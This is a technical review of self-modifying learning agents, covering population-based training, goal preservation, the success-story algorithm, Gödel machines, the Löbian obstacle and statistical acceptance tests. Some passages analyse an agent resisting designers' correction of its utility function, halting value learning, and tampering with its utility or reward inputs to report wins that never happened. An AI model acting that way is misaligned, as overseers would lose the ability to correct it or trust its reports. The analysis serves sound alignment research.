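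PBT improved accuracy faster, changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. Better predictions could explain part of this, since a more accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, so the team compared learners with and without PBT at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with larger changes in users above 60% accuracy and smaller changes below it, which supports the team's explanation for the more accurate learners. However, the team built the influence on users into the simulation, and the result held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

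Context swapping barely affected these changes under PBT, and without PBT it mainly slowed learning. The method assumes that all copies of the environment stay similar. Here each copy developed its own audience, so a prediction that was right in one could be wrong in another. Real services have the same problem, because a recommender changes its audience over months and its operator can't easily swap that audience for an equivalent one.

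### Three kinds of agent that can change their goal

PBT favours influence on the future without representing the future. A planning agent can also consider changing itself, and its incentives then depend on how it evaluates the change. Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goal, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalised this argument and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

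In their model, the agent chooses an action in the world at each step and may also choose its next utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. Suppose it considers replacing its utility function $u$ with $u'$, which would change its policy from $\pi$ to $\pi'$. Let $V(u, \pi)$ be the expected score, according to $u$, of a future in which policy $\pi$ acts. The three agents evaluate the replacement differently:

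- A hedonistic agent computes $V(u', \pi)$. It judges the future by the new utility function.
- An ignorant agent computes $V(u, \pi)$. It overlooks the effect of the change on its own later actions.
- A realistic agent computes $V(u, \pi')$. It foresees that effect and judges it by its current utility function.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can make its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A version with two steps is enough to compare the agents. At the first step, the agent may use the command or not. At the second, it makes one move in a chess puzzle, and its original utility is 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 otherwise. An agent that tries solves the puzzle 60% of the time. After the command, all moves look equally good to the agent, so suppose it moves at random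 and solves the puzzle 10% of the time. If only the second step counts, the expected scores are:

| Agent | Keeps its goal | Uses the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | uses the command |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent gains by changing its goal. The ignorant agent has no reason to either change or keep its goal, so it may damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent predicts that the command would leave it half a puzzle worse off on average.

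Under the general theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also chooses optimal actions according to the original utility function. The agent can still rewrite its code, for example to run faster, as long as the rewrite doesn't lower expected utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier version, in which the agent modified itself only if doing so was a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues let the agent break ties in any way, so their result covers all optimal policies.

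The proof needs strong assumptions:

- The initial policy is exactly optimal.
- The agent knows what each possible self-modification would do.
- The utility functions, and the agent's beliefs about the environment, depend on actions and events in the world but not on the modifications themselves.
- Only the agent changes its policy or utility function.

The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent's own actions lead to, so a later policy may be bad in situations the agent never expects to reach. The theorem does not cover tampering with the agent's inputs either. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, but if that function scores reported wins, the program could still alter the board software to report wins that never happened.

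PBT violates the last assumption on the list because its changes come from outside the learner. If designers trained a population of realistic agents with PBT, an agent could lose its goal whenever another agent with a different goal scored higher. The agent would never have chosen that change, so the theorem does not rule it out.

Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers specified the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they intended the function to improve as the agent learns what people want, the agent has a reason to stop that learning and keep its current function. The agent may also remove a rule that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers the score it expects.

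The assumption that an agent knows the consequences of its modifications is the furthest from practice. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to relax it, so that an agent could learn what its modifications do. Such an agent would have to try some changes before it could tell whether they were harmful.

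## The success-story algorithm: undoing changes not followed by higher reward

An agent that can't predict the effect of changing itself can still try a change, watch its reward, and undo the change if the reward doesn't rise. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes learners built on this idea. Each learner has a single life in which the clock never resets between tasks, and time spent learning also counts. The goal is to earn reward faster as life goes on. A fixed procedure, the success-story algorithm, keeps a record of past changes and occasionally undoes some of them.

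### A policy that contains its own learning instructions

A learner's policy is everything in the learner that can change. *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) calls a policy self-modifying if it includes parts of the algorithm that changes the policy.

In the version called incremental self-improvement, the policy is a table of probabilities. The learner has a row of program cells, and each cell has a probability for each of seven instructions. A pointer moves along the row. The learner draws an instruction using the probabilities of the current cell, draws the instruction's arguments from the cells after it, and executes the result. Four instructions copy numbers or do arithmetic, and one sends the pointer back to the start. The other two control learning:

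- IncProb raises one probability in the table by 15%, then rescales that cell's probabilities so that they sum to 1.
- EndSelfMod switches IncProb off until a certain number of further non-zero rewards have arrived, which then triggers a check of past changes.

IncProb can also make itself more likely. If its arguments select IncProb in cell 16, where all seven instructions have probability 1/7, the probability that the cell produces IncProb rises from 0.143 to 0.161. The learning rule is whatever sequence of instructions the table tends to produce, rather than a separate program. No probability can fall below 0.001, so every instruction remains possible.

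These sequences are random at first, so many of the changes will do harm. The success-story algorithm can undo them, whereas Irie and colleagues' self-referential matrix keeps every change it makes.

### The stack and the criterion

Before each change, the learner saves the old probabilities on a stack, a list from which the newest entry always comes off first. The stack also holds checkpoints, each recording a time and the total reward up to then. A check works as follows:

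1. Compare the average reward per step since the newest checkpoint with the average since the checkpoint below it, or since the start of life if there is none.
2. If the first average is higher, store a new checkpoint and stop.
3. Otherwise, restore the policy as it was at the newest checkpoint, delete that checkpoint, and compare again.

Let $R(t)$ be the total reward up to time $t$, and let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$ be the surviving checkpoints. After a check at time $t$,

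$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}.$$

For example, suppose the algorithm runs a check at $t = 100$, when the total reward is 50. It has one checkpoint at step 40, when the total reward was 14, and another at step 70, when it was 35. Since step 70 the learner has earned 15 in 30 steps, or 0.5 per step. Since step 40 it has earned 36 in 60 steps, or 0.6 per step. The newer rate is lower, so the algorithm undoes every change after step 70. It then keeps the changes between steps 40 and 70, because the rate of 0.6 since step 40 is higher than the lifetime average of 0.5. The learner continues from step 100 with the policy it had at step 70.

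The average since step 40 covers the periods before and after step 70, so comparing it with the average since step 70 is equivalent to comparing those two periods. The learner earned 0.7 per step between steps 40 and 70, so the later changes were kept only if it earned more than 0.7 per step after step 70.

The algorithm can stop at the first successful comparison because the older ones then hold automatically. When it stored checkpoint $t_2$, the rate between $t_1$ and $t_2$ was already higher than the rate before $t_1$. If the rate since $t_2$ is higher still, the average since $t_1$ has also gone up.

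An early change gets credit for all later reward, including reward from later changes that it may have made possible. A change that lowers reward at first can be kept if no check takes place before it leads to higher reward. This is why Schmidhuber and colleagues let the policy influence when checks happen.

### Levin search with and without undoing

The clearest test of undoing used a simpler learner, whose only learning action was to run a fixed program called adaptive Levin search. Levin search looks for a program that solves a task, giving more probable programs more running time. It doubles the time limits in each round, so a program that never halts cannot block the search. After finding a program that works, the adaptive version raises the probability of each instruction in that program a fraction of the way towards 1.

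The programs steered an agent through a 23-by-23 maze. The agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked or a side was open. The learner had to find the first four of seven increasingly difficult goals, then the first five, the first six and all seven, with ten rounds on each set. One version reset its probabilities for each new set, and the other kept them. The table gives the steps needed in the first round on each set, in thousands.

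| Method | 4 goals | 5 goals | 6 goals | 7 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search alone | 8.7 | 1,024 | 10,530 | 27,820 |
| Adaptive, fresh start | 12.9 | 382 | 553 | 650 |
| Adaptive, fresh start, with undoing | 12.2 | 237 | 331 | 405 |
| Adaptive, carried over | 13.0 | 487 | 192 | 289 |
| Adaptive, carried over, with undoing | 11.5 | 345 | 85 | 230 |

Undoing helped in every comparison. (The paper's text gives the largest speed-up with carried-over probabilities as 26%, but the six-goal figures imply 126%.)

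Over all 40 rounds, carrying probabilities over without undoing took 1.82 million steps, more than the 1.67 million with fresh starts. With undoing, carrying them over took 0.87 million steps, fewer than the 1.05 million with fresh starts. What the learner kept from earlier tasks therefore slowed it down overall unless the algorithm removed part of it. For example, the shortest program for goal 5 ended with a turn, while the best program for goal 6 needed a jump instruction in the same place. After goal 5, the turn had become so probable that goal 6 was hard to find. Undoing some of the changes to the probabilities made jumps likely again. By the end, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 without undoing.

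Some of the old bias remained. With undoing, the carried-over version needed a total of 9,920 steps in the last rounds on the four sets, while the version with fresh starts needed 6,230.

Schmidhuber and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method on these same tasks, trying 95 values, and their tables give no spread across runs. The exact ratios are therefore less reliable than a result that doesn't depend on tuning. The learner with undoing solved every task at every learning rate tried, while the carried-over version without undoing worked only at small rates.

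(In a separate maze with 952 open squares, Levin search alone found a shortest path after 97 million steps. Random search and Q-learning with limited observations failed within a billion. That favours searching for programs in such mazes but doesn't test undoing.)

### Learning how to self-modify

The detailed test of incremental self-improvement used arithmetic. The learner received numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ and had to leave the right answer in a particular memory cell. The tasks progressed from $x + y$ to $x + y - z$, then to $(x + y - z)^2$, $(x + y - z)^4$ and $(x + y - z)^8$. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0.

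After about 100 million trials, the learner computed the eighth power almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracted twice, squared the result three times and jumped back to the start. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials for the last function. But random search is a weak baseline, because the learner had easier tasks to build on. They did not test a fixed rule that strengthened successful instructions, which might have done well on the same sequence of tasks.

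The learner executed about 500,000 self-modifications, and roughly 200 were still in force at the end. It used IncProb much more often soon after the start than near the end. This looks like learning when to learn, though Schmidhuber and colleagues say it is hard to establish how far the system used self-modification to improve self-modification. The final program contains neither IncProb nor EndSelfMod, so further learning would depend on instructions the learner now draws very rarely.

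They also summarise a test with two agents in a partly observable world of 600 by 500 pixels. One agent had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open a second door before either could reach the goal. The agents received reward only at the goal, which they initially reached about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. After 130,000 trials, the average trial was 60 times shorter (mean of four simulations). Several versions of Q-learning could not solve the task.

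### Learning when to use a neural network

Arithmetic instructions are a clumsy way to recognise patterns, so *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (Bossens et al., 2019) gave a self-modifying policy additional instructions for consulting and changing a neural network. In one version, the policy could change the weights of a small network one at a time. In another, it controlled a deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN), a version of DQN with a memory of past observations. The policy chose when to consult the DRQN, for how long, how much to explore while doing so, and when to train it.

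The tests used ten easy and ten difficult 13-by-13 mazes, in which the agent sensed only its four neighbouring squares. When it reached the goal, it received a reward of 1 and returned to a start square, with no signal that an episode had ended. Each learner had 5 million steps in an easy maze and 80 million in a difficult one. The table gives average lifetime reward as a fraction of the optimum, over 20 runs.

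| Learner | Easy, fixed start | Easy, random start | Difficult, fixed start | Difficult, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Self-modifying policy alone | 0.313 | 0.284 | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Policy with small network | 0.325 | 0.308 | 0.069 | 0.054 |
| DRQN alone | 0.615 | 0.572 | 0.304 | 0.295 |
| Policy with DRQN | 0.592 | 0.542 | 0.310 | 0.361 |

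The small network helped significantly in difficult mazes. The DRQN accounted for most of the best results, and the policy's lead over the DRQN alone in difficult mazes was not significant. The clearer benefit was that the combined learner got stuck less often. With random starts in difficult mazes, the DRQN alone earned no reward in 24% of the 10,000-step periods, compared with 3% for the combination. The policy also learned when to use perception. Early in its life, the combined learner consulted the network 70–90% of the time near the goal, but only 20–60% of the time in misleading corridors, where the network's advice was poor.

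The evidence about undoing is weaker because every self-modifying learner used the success-story algorithm, so no comparison isolates its contribution. In the combined learner, training the DRQN put nothing on the stack, so the algorithm could not undo the network's weight changes. It could undo only changes to the probability table and to a set of stored experiences that determined when the policy stopped using the network.

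### What the criterion guarantees

After every check, the surviving changes satisfy the chain of inequalities, whatever the environment. This guarantee covers only reward already received. It doesn't establish that a change caused the improvement that followed it, or that future reward will be higher. A learner that never changes anything also satisfies the inequalities. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the surviving changes assumes that what has seemed useful so far will remain useful until the next check. They give no bound on how fast the learner improves.

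A single life provides little evidence about each change. *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning* (Schmidhuber, 1999) describes the average reward since a change as the only training example for judging it. Suppose every step earns 1 with probability 0.5, and a change raises this to 0.55. If the period before the change lasted 30 steps, there is a 29% chance that its average reward was above 0.55 by luck. The algorithm will then eventually undo the good change, unless later changes raise reward further. It is equally likely that the earlier average was below 0.45, in which case a change that lowers the probability to 0.45 looks like an improvement in the long run. Waiting longer makes the average after the change more accurate, but not the average before it, because that period is over.

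Later failures can also cause the algorithm to undo a good change. In the worked example, suppose the learner had earned nothing between steps 70 and 100, leaving its total at 35. The algorithm would first undo the changes after step 70. The average since step 40 would then be 21/60, or 0.35, which equals the lifetime average, so the algorithm would undo the earlier changes too, even though reward per step had doubled after them. Undoing the earlier changes makes sense if they caused the bad ones, but not if the environment stopped giving reward for unrelated reasons.

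Harmful changes can survive beneath good ones for the same reason. Once a later change raises the reward, the reward measured since each earlier checkpoint rises too. Bossens and colleagues suspect this happened within single bundles of changes, where large gains from some changes hid small losses from others. They also found a sudden peak in surviving changes at the end of each run, because the algorithm had checked the newest ones only a few times.

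A changing environment causes similar errors. If a task becomes easier just after a policy change, the algorithm credits the change. Population-based training is less prone to this because it compares learners over the same period. However, the success-story algorithm saves the old policy, so unlike population-based training, it can undo a change whose quick gain fades.

Schmidhuber and colleagues reply that later checks can still remove any change. They limit their claims to environments where lasting improvement is possible, and acknowledge that if reward keeps falling whatever the learner does, only an empty history of changes meets the criterion. Competition does not necessarily prevent lasting improvement. In a game where three agents chased one another, each could still build up a history of useful changes by losing less and less often.

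The main remedy proposed for noise is to let the policy learn to postpone checks. Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, says the method automatically learns to wait until its reward statistics are reliable. The arithmetic experiment gives little support for this, because the designers fixed the wait at five rewards and the policy could choose only when the wait began. A policy that learned how long to wait would have to do so from the same noisy comparisons.

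### What the policy cannot edit

The policy can change how often it modifies itself, where in the table it does so and, within limits, when the next check comes. The comparison rule, the stack, the clock and the reward signal stay fixed, as do the instruction set, the 15% step of IncProb and the minimum probability. In the version by Bossens and colleagues, the policy can read the stack's length but has no instruction for editing its entries.

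The choice of instructions can greatly affect performance. Bossens and colleagues included about ten copies of each self-modification instruction to make self-modifications more common and more varied in size. Without the extra copies, the score of the policy with the small network fell from 0.069 to 0.041 in difficult mazes with a fixed start.

The 1997 design runs a check only after a non-zero reward, so a change that stopped all reward would also prevent the check that could undo it. The floor protects against this by keeping every instruction possible, so the learner may still find a reward by chance and trigger the check.

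Undoing a change also discards information, because the algorithm keeps no copy of the rejected policy. Some later coding agents archive weaker variants in case they lead to something better. And because the criterion counts only measured reward, the algorithm would also keep a change that raised the measurement without improving performance on the task, for example by exploiting a faulty sensor. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber proposed later, requires a proof that a change is worthwhile before making it.

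## The Gödel machine: changing only what is proved better

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) divided the Gödel machine's software, $p$, into two parts that share the computer's time. A solver interacts with the environment using any existing method, such as reinforcement learning. A proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite $p$, called the switch program, and a proof that running it now is better than continuing with the current $p$. When the searcher finds both, the machine runs the switch program, which may replace any part of $p$, including the solver, the searcher, the axioms and the utility function. It cannot change the clock or the incoming data.

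### The axioms and the target theorem

The machine can reason about its own future only if its axioms describe the machine and its surroundings. The initial axioms cover:

- **Hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's state $s$.
- **Initial state:** what the memory contains at the start, including $p$ itself. This isn't circular, since a program can contain its own full description, as programs that print their own code do.
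- **Environment:** how inputs may respond to the machine's outputs. These axioms can be as weak as "some computable probability distribution produces the inputs" or as strong as a complete description.
- **Rewards and costs:** which inputs count as reward, and what each computation or action costs.
- **Utility:** the overall goal, for example the expected sum of rewards $r$ from now until the end of the machine's life at time $T$,

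$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\Big].$$

The machine also needs the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying an inference rule to earlier lines, or recording the memory contents it reads, so it never has to check a finished proof for invalid steps.

The searcher is looking for a proof of the target theorem. Let $b$ be a bit in memory that determines whether the switch program runs at time $t_1$, and let $s \oplus (b=1)$ be the state $s$ with that bit set to 1. The target theorem is

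$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (b=1), Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (b=0), Env(t_1)].$$

In words, running the switch program at $t_1$ has higher expected utility than letting $p$ continue, including its search. The time $t_1$ lies slightly in the future because checking the result also takes time. If too little time remains before $t_1$, the machine does not switch.

Schmidhuber gives an example in which the proof is easy. Suppose pulling a lever earns a reward of 1 per step, no action can earn more, and the solver is in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. With 1,000 steps left, a switch program that takes one step to install and then keeps pulling the lever earns 999. If the searcher would need at least ten more steps to find and install any alternative, continuing to search earns at most 990. The machine can therefore prove that switching now earns more, without predicting what it would otherwise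 have done.

### Why the optimality proof is short

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any utility function the axioms can express, provided the axioms are consistent. If the machine runs a switch program after proving the target theorem, running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another switch program later.

The proof takes a few lines because setting $b = 0$ leaves the searcher running. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already includes every later switch, with its probability and the utility lost while waiting for it. Suppose a rewrite is worth 80, freezing the current software is worth 60, and continued search has an even chance of ending with 110 or 70. Continuing is worth 90, so the target theorem is false and a machine with true axioms keeps searching, whereas a greedy machine that compared the rewrite only with freezing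 would switch.

The same comparison covers changes to the searcher and changes to how later searchers will change themselves. Schmidhuber describes all these levels as "collapsed into one". Earlier systems used a fixed outer controller to evaluate changes to the inner learner, whereas the Gödel machine uses its initial acceptance rule to evaluate replacements for the rule itself.

"Globally optimal" here means optimal only among the programs the searcher would find within the machine's lifetime, so a far better program might exist without affecting the comparison. The theorem follows almost directly from Schmidhuber's definition of the target, so the hard part is proving target theorems.

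Consistency is also too weak an assumption, since consistent axioms can be false. If the axioms imply that the lever always gives a reward, but it actually breaks after 100 pulls, the machine may correctly deduce from them that it should delete everything except the lever-pulling code. Without its searcher, it could not recover when the lever broke. The guarantee holds only if the axioms are true of the hardware and the environment.

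A mistaken utility function is equally hard to correct because the machine, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, evaluates any replacement using its current utility function.

### No bound on the search

The initial searcher applies Levin search to programs that generate proofs. In phase $i$, it runs every program $w$ whose probability $P(w)$ is at least $2^{-i}$ for at most $2^i P(w)$ steps. If some program finds proofs in $f(k)$ steps for tasks of difficulty $k$, the search takes at most a constant times $f(k)$ steps.

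The constant is $1/P(w)$, up to a small factor, and it can be enormous. A program of ten instructions, each chosen from 32, has probability $2^{-50}$. If it takes 1,000 steps to produce its proof, the searcher completes it only in phase 60, by which time the search may have taken about $2 \times 10^{18}$ steps, or more than 70 years at a billion steps per second. The machine could shorten later searches by improving its searcher, but it must first find a proof that the improvement is worthwhile. The theorem doesn't limit $f(k)$ either.

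A useful proof may also not exist. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent system that includes arithmetic and whose axioms a computer can list leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove, and that some environments and utility functions make all target theorems unprovable. He replies that humans face the same limits. That seems hasty, because engineers routinely adopt changes based on tests, without proof.

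He answers more convincingly the objection that Rice's theorem rules out interesting proofs. By that theorem, no algorithm can decide non-trivial properties of programs in general, but the result concerns all programs over infinitely many inputs. A machine with a finite life needs to prove facts only about particular programs and a limited number of events.

The paper reports no implementation. It ends with the practical question of which theorems designers should supply as extra axioms so that the first proof searcher doesn't have to prove them.

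### Löb's theorem

An agent that acts only on proofs faces another difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, when it considers a successor that also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced the name in their 2013 work on "tiling" agents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes these as agents that approve the construction of very similar agents.

Let $T$ be a formal system that includes arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves $\varphi$. To show that its own proofs of $\varphi$ are reliable, $T$ would have to prove $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, meaning that if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ already proves $\varphi$. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains, a proof system can therefore show that its proofs of a statement are reliable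 only when it can already prove that statement.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists the three conditions the theorem needs. If $T$ proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. $T$ proves that anything implied by a provable statement, through a provable implication, is provable too. And $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. The argument also uses a self-referential sentence $\psi$, which $T$ proves equivalent to $\Box\psi \to \varphi$. It runs as follows:

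1. Since $T$ proves $\psi \to (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$, the first two conditions give $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
2. The third condition gives $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
3. If $T$ also proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, it proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
4. That statement is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$, and therefore also $\Box\psi$.
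5. From $\Box\psi$ and $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, $T$ proves $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is the false statement $0 = 1$, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that a system that proves its own consistency also proves $0 = 1$, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why a proof-based agent cannot trust its copy

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked through the consequence for a simple agent. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component may suggest another action, with a proof in $T$ that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid.

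Now suppose the agent considers installing a successor with the same design and the same system $T$. Let $\varphi(a)$ say that action $a$ is at least as good as the successor's fallback. The agent would like to reason like this:

1. The successor's code shows that it will take either its fallback action or some action $a$ for which $T$ proves $\varphi(a)$.
2. If it takes the fallback, the result is no worse than the fallback.
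3. If it takes another action, $T$ proves $\varphi(a)$, so $\varphi(a)$ is true.
4. Either way, the successor does at least as well as its fallback.

The third step fails. The agent can't check the successor's proof, because the successor has not yet made its observation or found its proof. The agent would instead need $T$ to prove $\Box\varphi(a) \to \varphi(a)$ for every possible action. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove $\varphi(a)$ for every action, including the most destructive ones. Unless the fallback is the worst choice available, $T$ would prove something false.

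The problem also arises when the agent leaves its code unchanged, because its future self is then a successor with the same system. An outside observer who believes $T$'s theorems can carry out all four steps, but the agent cannot do so inside $T$.

Simply adding an axiom of self-trust makes $T$ inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares show how this could affect behaviour. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, unchanged, until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting seems fine. Every later self reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent using ordinary set theory can't complete the argument, so it presses the button. The obstacle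 therefore prevents some bad decisions as well as good ones, and a solution has to allow the good ones while still preventing the bad ones.

### Weaker successors and other replies

The simplest reply is to give each successor a weaker system. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and form $T_{n+1}$ by adding to $T_n$ an axiom that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent using $T_7$ can trust a successor using $T_6$, which can trust one using $T_5$. After seven rewrites, the agent reaches $T_0$ and cannot justify another by this argument. Starting with a larger $n$ allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many.

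Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of true theories in which each $T_n$ proves that $T_{n+1}$ is sound for a limited class of statements, so the rewrites never have to stop. These statements have the form "for every $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$ holds", where a computer can check each case. "The system does no serious damage in the first $\ell$ steps, for any $\ell$" has this form, but "Someone will eventually press the button" doesn't, which presumably blocks the original procrastination argument.

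Comparisons of utility can also take this form if later rewards count for less and the total weight of all rewards is finite. The agent then proves that, for all times s and t, the new action's utility up to s, plus the most it could still earn after s, is at least the fallback's utility up to t. This works when the utilities and weights are computable fractions, so it covers some realistic goals but not arbitrary expected utility.

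In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares place such results within the broader problem of how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The agent cannot predict each action of a more intelligent successor, so it needs general reasons to trust how the successor chooses. The ascending sequence provides such reasons for a restricted class of goals.

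Other replies use probability instead of certainty. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents would approve their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for several agents that maximise expected utility. However, Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues still suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

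Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. In the long run, it learns to trust its own later probabilities. Löb's theorem forbids this form of self-trust for proofs. However, the result is about beliefs in the limit, and an agent that acts on those beliefs needs a further argument before it can approve a successor. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers it plausible that an estimator based on revisable arguments could also trust itself, since later arguments can correct its mistakes.

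Restricting the successor is a more modest option. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces provability with a weaker notion of when a statement is assertible, and considers a second agent that may think but not act. The paper suggests that this restriction could mean, for a self-modifying machine, limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

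### How the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

Löb's theorem limits which target theorems the machine can prove. This is consistent with the global optimality theorem, which describes what follows once the machine has proved one.

A target theorem only compares the utility of two futures, so the machine can change itself without first proving that its axioms are sound. In the lever example, the machine doesn't need to trust its later proofs, because the new program contains no proof searcher and the limit on reward per step also limits what the machine could have earned by keeping the old one.

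Trust matters when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. Suppose a switch program would make the searcher twice as fast. Schmidhuber suggests that the benefit of speeding up part of the searcher may be easy to prove. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if the rewrites they justify are useful. The machine can prove that each later rewrite will come with a proof, in its own system, of higher utility. To conclude that these rewrites really will have higher utility, it needs the same step from "provable" to "true" that Löb's theorem blocks.

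In a particular environment, the machine might get around this by proving directly what later rewrites can and can't do, but it cannot use the general argument that convinces its designers. Comparing a rewrite with leaving $p$ alone doesn't avoid the difficulty either, because the machine would still be searching for proofs if it left $p$ alone. Fallenstein and Soares say their agent becomes essentially a Gödel machine if its fallback also goes on searching for proofs, and that targets then become very difficult to prove. The machine would probably be able to make rewrites whose effects it can trace directly, but would miss many improvements to its own reasoning.

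### Replacing proof with a fixed budget for error

Some later systems accept changes on empirical evidence instead. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, uses benchmark results. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines* (a different Wu from the one behind the short-horizon analysis), use statistical tests that share a fixed budget for error. For each attempt to confirm a change, their method works as follows:

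1. Choose a candidate using development data, then freeze the candidate, the current version and the test.
2. Reserve an error level $\alpha_k$ for this attempt, the $k$th, before seeing any results from it.
3. Compare the two versions on new samples, where $X_i$, between −1 and 1, is the candidate's score minus the current version's score.
4. Install the candidate if the evidence is strong enough. Otherwise keep the current version, without refunding $\alpha_k$.

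One of their tests multiplies the evidence after each comparison:

$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + \lambda X_i), \qquad \text{accept when } E_n \ge 1/\alpha_k.$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each result counts, and the full method can average over several values of $\lambda$. If the candidate is no better, each factor averages at most 1, so the chance that $E_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha_k$ is at most $\alpha_k$. The tester may therefore check the evidence repeatedly and stop early.

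With $\alpha_k = 0.05/[k(k+1)]$, the levels add up to at most 0.05, however many attempts there are. The required evidence is 40 at the first attempt, 120 at the second and 2,200 at the tenth. If $\lambda = 0.5$ and the candidate wins every comparison outright, it needs 10, 12 and 19 wins respectively.

The main guarantee, which comes from adding the chances of error, is that the probability of ever installing a change that doesn't improve the measured utility is at most 5%, even if earlier decisions influence later proposals. If the utility measure also stays the same, there is at least a 95% probability that the system's true score never falls. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will accept any changes.

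This is a weaker requirement than the Gödel machine's, even apart from the chance of error. It compares the candidate with the current version on one measure, whereas the Gödel machine compares the whole future with and without the change. A change that lowers the score now but makes much better changes possible later will normally fail. The system must also have no control over the evaluator, the test or the record of how much of the allowed error has been used. This restriction avoids the Löbian obstacle, because the system never has to approve a new verifier, but it also prevents the system from improving its own acceptance rule, as a Gödel machine can.

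### What the error budget costs

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program that estimates the integrals of 36 functions. Each change altered the number of intervals the program used, and the score was the share of functions whose integrals it estimated accurately enough. Because the team knew every true score, they could count mistakes exactly. The table gives results at the looser of two accuracy requirements, over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds.

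| Acceptance rule | Runs with a non-improving change | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-comparison screening only | 76.5% | 75.82% | 320 |
| 5% error allowed per attempt | 0% | 77.68% | 2,634 |
| 5% error allowed in total | 0% | 77.66% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.22% | 0 |

Careful testing prevented mistakes, but the shared budget worked no better than testing each attempt at 5%. Under the stricter accuracy requirement, even screening alone produced no mistakes and reached the same final score.

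In four simulated settings with noisy effects, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs containing a mistake from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%, but final utility was lower in all four. Almost all the mistakes it prevented involved changes that had no effect and so did no damage, while the stricter test also rejected some useful changes. The test had a 28.7% chance of accepting a change with a true gain of 0.10 at a level of 0.05, but only a 4.6% chance at the level for the tenth attempt.

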